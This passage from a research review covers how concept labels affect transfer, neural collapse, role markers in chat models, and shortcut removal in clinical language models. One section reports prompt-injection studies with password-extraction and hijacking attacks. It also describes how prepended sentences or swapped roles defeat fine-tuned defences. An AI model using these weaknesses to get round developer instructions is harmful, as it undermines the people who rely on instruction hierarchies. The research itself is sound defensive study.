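| Standard (softmax cross-entropy) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| Extra penalty on last-layer weights | 77.7% | 0.57 | 50.3% | 70.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 62.0% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 39.8% |

All eight alternatives separated the classes more than the standard objective did, and seven of them were significantly more accurate on ImageNet. But the more an objective separated the classes, the lower its average accuracy on the new tasks tended to be (rank correlation −0.93). Kornblith and colleagues also changed a single setting of the cosine objective, which rules out most other explanations. As separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 77.6%, while accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

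Sharp class separation mainly makes hidden states harder to reuse for other concepts. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new task, the gap between objectives almost disappeared, with averages between 85.1% and 86.4%. When the classes stayed the same but the images changed, the objectives also differed much less than they did on new classes. A model that separates toxic from harmless text very sharply might be a poor basis for a later sarcasm probe, but these experiments give little reason to expect that it would miss toxicity on a new forum.

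### Neural collapse

In the extreme case, known as neural collapse, the hidden states of all training examples in a class converge on a single point. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives an example with ten kinds of image, grouped into two superclasses of five, such as animals and objects. A network learns only to tell animals from objects. If the hidden states of new images also collapse completely, every animal has the same hidden state, and no classifier fitted to the hidden states can tell a cat from a horse. It can only guess among the five kinds in each superclass, which gives at best 20% accuracy on the ten kinds. A network trained only to tell toxic from harmless text could lose the difference between an insult and a threat in the same way.

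Hui and colleagues never saw complete collapse on new images. But in their experiments with handwritten digits and photographs, the more a network had collapsed on its training data, the worse it did after they fine-tuned it to recognise the finer classes.

Two months earlier, Galanti, György and Hutter had reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021). They trained networks on 5 to 60 classes, then fitted a simple classifier to the hidden states using five examples of each new class. With more training classes, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy on them rose. Hui and colleagues reply that this doesn't meet their definition of collapse, which requires the hidden states of new examples to converge on single points as training continues, even if the training set is small.

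The results conflict less than the conclusions do. In Galanti and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on more classes tended to show less collapse on those classes. A network that has to keep sixty classes apart can't discard as much information as one that separates two. This favours labelling several types of abuse over labelling text only as toxic or harmless.

Later work on images tried to keep the benefits of collapse without its drawbacks. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one network. Layers with more collapse were better at flagging images unlike any in training (correlation 0.77) but worse at supporting classifiers for new classes (correlation −0.60). They therefore discouraged collapse in the main network and confined it to an added part near the output. *Directional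 Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) relaxes the requirement further, to collapse only along the directions that matter for the decision. Concept flags are similar because their auxiliary loss acts on a few reserved numbers and leaves the others free.

Language models resist collapse because predicting a word takes far more information than predicting its category. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) sorted next tokens into ten categories of similar tokens and measured how the hidden states of 14 models varied. In 13 of the models, differences between categories made up only 4% to 12% of the variance, while differences between contexts that lead to the same next token made up 79% to 91%. Abrahao also proves that, for two-token categories, hidden states must stay spread out wherever the choice between the tokens depends on context.

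Those categories differ from concepts like toxicity, and Abrahao did not test transfer. Still, the result suggests that collapse is a greater risk when the label is the only training target, as in a fine-tuned toxicity classifier, than when the model also keeps predicting text.

### Role markers that the model ignores

Most chat models already depend on explicit labels. Special markers in the input distinguish the developer's instructions, which the model should follow, from the user's text. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model to use these markers or only to recognise what attacks look like.

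An experiment with GPT-3.5 pointed to the second explanation. The developer's instructions specified when the model should refuse, and Wang and colleagues then added an order to ignore these constraints. Before security fine-tuning, the model still refused 100% of the time when the order came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. After fine-tuning, it refused more than 99% of the time in both cases, so it had become less sensitive to who gave the order.

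For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 2,300 examples. In each one, the developer set a task, such as deciding whether a question asks for a fact or an opinion. The user's message could pass for an instruction, but the correct reply treated it as material for the task. The tests deliberately used a different situation, in which the developer told the model to guard a password and the user tried to get round that instruction with attacks collected from two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. None of the training examples contained attacks, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

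The table shows how often the model resisted.

| Attack | Original model | Fine-tuned | With swapped examples | With a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarising | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The fine-tuned model did well on the first two attacks, but its output hardly changed when Wang and colleagues swapped the developer's text with the user's. It was identifying instructions by the kind of task they described, such as checking grammar, rather than by the marker. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, as the third column of figures shows.

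The improved model had learned a different shortcut, which was to obey whatever came near the start of the text. Wang and colleagues put a few harmless sentences, beginning with "You are an AI assistant", in front of the developer's main instruction. On one simplified attack, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after the instruction. Putting blank tokens in front of the instruction also weakened the model's defence, and so did changing only the numbers that mark each token's position.

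Every training example had correct markers, yet the model relied on other cues. Wang and colleagues suspect that a few marker tokens are too weak a signal, and training the markers' own vectors barely helped. They instead put a gap in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's. If the developer's text ends at position 8, the user's text starts at 521 instead of 9, so every token carries a signal of its source. ASIDE does something similar by rotating the input vectors.

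The gap alone helped less than swapped examples against the two hardest attacks. Combined with swapped examples, the gap made the model more resistant than the other methods tested, including extra training examples with sentences in front of the instruction. Accuracy with ordinary password attempts stayed between 96% and 98%. Fixing shortcuts one at a time may never end, since the next one is unknown. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes worse failures when models trained to resist attacks act as agents over several steps.

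### Labelling the shortcut instead of the concept

Developers can also use labels to mark what a model should ignore. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, fine-tuned models to use discharge notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Separators, templates and placeholders for deleted names may predict death in one hospital's records even though they contain no information about the patient's condition.

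Mu and Chen trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of a medical language model and had another language model interpret each feature three times. They put a feature on the suppression list only if all three interpretations called it a formatting or anonymisation artefact unrelated to mortality. During fine-tuning, they removed these features from the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state − the sum, over all listed features, of (feature value × feature direction)

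Everything else passes through unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to describe. As a control, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefacts and mortality-related features. The predictions improved when they blocked artefacts and got worse when they blocked mortality-related features, so the effect depended on which features they blocked.

They trained on notes from MIMIC-IV and also tested on 42,548 notes from the older MIMIC-III. The table shows results on the older notes for one version of the method. F1 is high when a model catches most deaths and raises few false alarms, and calibration error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the actual death rates.

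| Model and training | F1 | Detection score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.297 | 0.803 | 0.233 |
| ClinicalBERT, artefacts removed | 0.321 | 0.814 | 0.150 |
| Clinical-Longformer, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.222 | 0.850 | 0.342 |
| Clinical-Longformer, artefacts removed | 0.331 | 0.843 | 0.222 |

Of the twelve versions tested on the older notes, F1 rose in nine, the detection score rose in eight and calibration error fell in ten. Better calibration probably explains much of the rise in F1, because Mu and Chen raised an alarm whenever the predicted probability exceeded 0.5. On the MIMIC-IV test notes, F1 did not improve significantly in any of eight comparisons when they instead used the best cut-off for each model.

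The older notes are also a mild test because they come from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen do not present them as a test of distribution shift. Ordinary fine-tuning scored a higher F1 on them than on the MIMIC-IV test notes, so its shortcuts show little sign of having failed. The autoencoders had also trained on MIMIC-III records. The study shows that labelled artefacts can be removed without much loss in performance, and often with some gain, but whether removing them protects a model in another hospital remains untested.

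Someone has to recognise a shortcut before it can be removed this way. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a case of shortcut learning and points out that nobody had thought to look for it. The paper therefore proposes GRASP, a method designed to find the unwanted feature without labels.

### A sequence of tests

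Four changes to the test data, starting with the narrowest, can help locate a shortcut. Researchers should apply them to the matched models trained with correct labels, shuffled labels and no labels, and measure both steering and detection.

Researchers can begin by rewording the text while keeping its meaning, as Maruyama and Pace did with harmful prompts. A drop in detection shows that the model or probe relied partly on vocabulary or sentence structure. If detection drops just as far for the probe on the model trained without labels, training with labels did not cause the problem. People need to check a sample of the reworded texts, because a rewrite that softens a threat changes the concept being tested, so the score should fall.

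The next step is to break the correlation between the concept and a suspected cue. If the suspected cue is slurs, this takes four groups of comments: toxic with slurs, toxic without slurs, harmless with slurs, and harmless without slurs. Each group needs its own score and enough comments to make that score precise. With 50 comments, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the model scores low only on toxic comments without slurs and harmless comments with slurs, it is relying on slurs.

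Researchers can also edit single comments so that only the cue changes, and see whether the model's prediction changes. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use such edits to reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut. They take a weighted average of its predictions over the edited versions, and come close to the accuracy of models fine-tuned on data in which the shortcut was balanced. Both the test and the fix cover only the cues that researchers have thought to check.

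If the model receives a label or marker at run time, the next tests should move, swap and remove it. A model that fails when a few neutral sentences come before the main instruction is probably relying on position. If swapping the contents of two roles leaves the output unchanged, the model is using the content and ignoring the marker. A model that fails without the marker depends on it, and testing the model trained with label dropout shows whether more unlabelled examples would help. The removal test needs prompts of several lengths, because a model may infer a missing label from a long text but not from a short one.

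Changing the domain comes last because it changes many things at once. Suppose a model passes the other tests on forum comments and then fails on private messages. It may rely on a cue that nobody tested, or the people who labelled the messages may have had a different idea of toxicity, so the same people should label a sample of both the comments and the messages. The researchers can then fit a new probe to a few hundred of the private messages. If it does well, the hidden states still hold the concept, and the failure came from the old probe or threshold. If it does poorly on the model trained with labels but well on the one trained without them, training with labels has probably removed information that private messages require, and a new probe cannot recover it.
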